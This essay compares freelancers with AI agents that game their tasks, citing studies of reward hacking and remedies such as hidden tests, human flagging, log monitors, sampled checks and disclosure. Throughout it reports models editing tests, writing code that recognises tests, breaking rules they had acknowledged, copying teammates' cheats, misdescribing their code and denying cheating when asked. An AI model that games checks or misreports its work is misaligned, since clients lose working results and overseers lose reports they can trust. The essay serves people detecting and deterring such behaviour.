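Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) support this. The cybersecurity tasks had explicit rules, and AISI counted an action as cheating only if it broke a rule or went outside the permitted scope. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated at least once. The Decoder describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. A more detailed brief would do little to stop an agent that knowingly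 breaks the rules.

Most failures caused by vague instructions involve no gaming. An agent that sends orders to the baker's old address has guessed wrong and gains nothing by it. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 43.4% as overeagerness. The true share of gaming could be higher, because people choose which incidents to post and may not notice a successful cheat.

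A vague brief is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for gaming, although it seems to make gaming more common in some settings.

### Padded hours and empty files

Freelancers can also get paid without doing the work. An hourly freelancer can leave the timer running while doing very little, and a fixed-price freelancer can submit an empty file and hope the client lets the review period pass. Marketplaces clearly expect some of this, since PLATFORM's dispute handlers looked for freelancers who had charged for work and delivered nothing, and Upwork protects hourly pay only if the time log shows relevant activity. No marketplace seems to have published how often it happens, so there is no human rate to compare with Gray Swan's.

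Freelancers and agents both respond to easily checked stand-ins for what the client wants, such as logged hours for progress or passed tests for a working program. The multitask model predicts that effort will move towards whatever the client measures, and it doesn't matter much whether the reward is money.

A freelancer who fakes a form does it for the $300, whereas an agent's habits come from training. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that badly designed training tasks can lead a model to learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward. If faking results earned rewards in training, the agent may keep doing it for a client even though it gets no reward.

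A client can deter a freelancer from faking work by checking only some jobs. Suppose that faking the order form saves a freelancer two hours, worth $60, and that getting caught costs the $300 fee and another $700 in future work because of a bad rating. Faking then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 6% (60/1,000), so a client who carefully checks one job in ten would deter this freelancer. An agent has no fee or rating to lose, so the same checks wouldn't deter it. They would catch one faked form in ten and leave the other nine in use.

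Another difference is that many copies of the same model work at once. A dishonest freelancer can cheat only a few clients a month, but a model that cheats in 0.8% of its runs would produce 8,000 faked results in a million jobs. The real number would probably be lower, since Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios that give models some incentive to cheat. But a developer who fixes the habit fixes it in every copy, and tests of one copy are good evidence about the rest, whereas testing one freelancer tells a client almost nothing about the next.

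Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the shared record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, while 32% cheated if they had seen no submissions.

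Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A freelancer who heard that a client had refused to pay for a trick would have good reason not to try it, but the agents seem to have treated the rejected work as an example to follow. A client with several agents on one project should therefore probably delete a faked result from the agents' shared files rather than just mark it as rejected.

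### Checks the agent can't see

The most direct remedy is to hide the check. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the repair tasks fell almost to zero, but agents also completed fewer of the original tasks, which were possible to solve. Giving agents read-only access to the tests avoided most of this loss and worked well for Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. However, read-only access did not stop agents from writing code that recognised a test.

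A client can also reveal some tests and keep others back. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) held back a random 30% of each programming problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. The hidden tests improved detection of cheating only slightly, but a language model that judged the work was highly effective in clear cases. A failed hidden test shows that the program is wrong, but not whether the agent cheated or made a mistake.

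Hidden checks can also be unfair. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other good solutions. An agent can't object to a test it can't see. The baker can mostly avoid this by stating the requirement and hiding only the details of the check. The brief would say that every order must reach the bakery's inbox, and the baker would later send a few orders without announcing the names, cakes or times.

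Another option is to let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. When Zhong and colleagues did this, GPT-5's cheating on conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1 improved much less. The agents did slightly worse on ordinary tasks, and someone has to deal with each flag. Limiting agents to one submission helped less, lowering cheating on average from 38% to 33% and honest success from 83% to 80%.

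### Looking through the agent's log

Language models can search an agent's log for signs of cheating far more cheaply than people can. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, these models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on repairs.

Cheats are even harder to find in longer logs. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test by researchers at Meta in which models looked for cheating in 169 logs of AI agents doing research. The logs had 264 commands on average, and typically only one of them was a cheat. The models were scored on F1, which combines the share of flagged commands that were cheats with the share of cheats found, and a perfect score is 100. Claude Opus 5 did best with 64.88, and all but two of the models scored below 53. Some missed many cheats, while others flagged many legitimate commands.

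Researchers can make shortcuts easier to detect by planting them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) puts shortcuts into tasks so that a program can tell whether an agent took one. A firm that uses agents heavily could do the same with a few invented jobs. This would measure how often an agent takes the planted shortcuts, but it wouldn't catch shortcuts that nobody had thought of.

### Checking a sample by hand

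People can confirm what a monitor finds. When NIST searched old test logs for cheating, it had people review every successful case its software detected, though the software may have missed others. People can also inspect a random sample of finished jobs, which doesn't depend on a monitor.

The cost of sampling rises sharply as cheating becomes rarer. If an agent cheats at rate *r* and a person checks *n* jobs, the chance of finding at least one cheat is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. The table shows how many checks would raise that chance to 95%, using Gray Swan's rates. It assumes each check takes half an hour at $30 an hour and never misses a cheat.

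| Model | Cheating rate | Jobs to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 | $60 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 | $540 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 | $1,080 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 | $5,595 |

The baker could do enough testing to discover that an agent cheats most of the time, but not enough to tell a good agent from a very good one. A marketplace, a developer or a tester such as Gray Swan is better placed to make that comparison because it can spread the cost over many clients. The baker would do better to spend the half hour checking the part of the website where faked work would do the most harm.

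### Requiring the agent to disclose shortcuts

A client can also tell the agent to list every shortcut it took and everything it left untested. This takes almost no effort and should catch honest lapses, such as a placeholder the agent forgot to replace, but it is much less effective against gaming. Constantin reports that most of the five models in the UK tests would not admit to cheating when asked. peralice found that Fable 5.2 had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid a real difference in what the code did.

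The strict instructions that cut GPT-5's cheating to 1% on short problems told the agent to explain any faulty test. They also told it to stop, so the drop can't be attributed to disclosure alone.

Disclosure is more useful if the client asks for statements that are easy to check. The baker has no way to test "I took no shortcuts", but can check "I sent three orders through the contact page at 2:15, and they arrived in the inbox you read" by opening the inbox.
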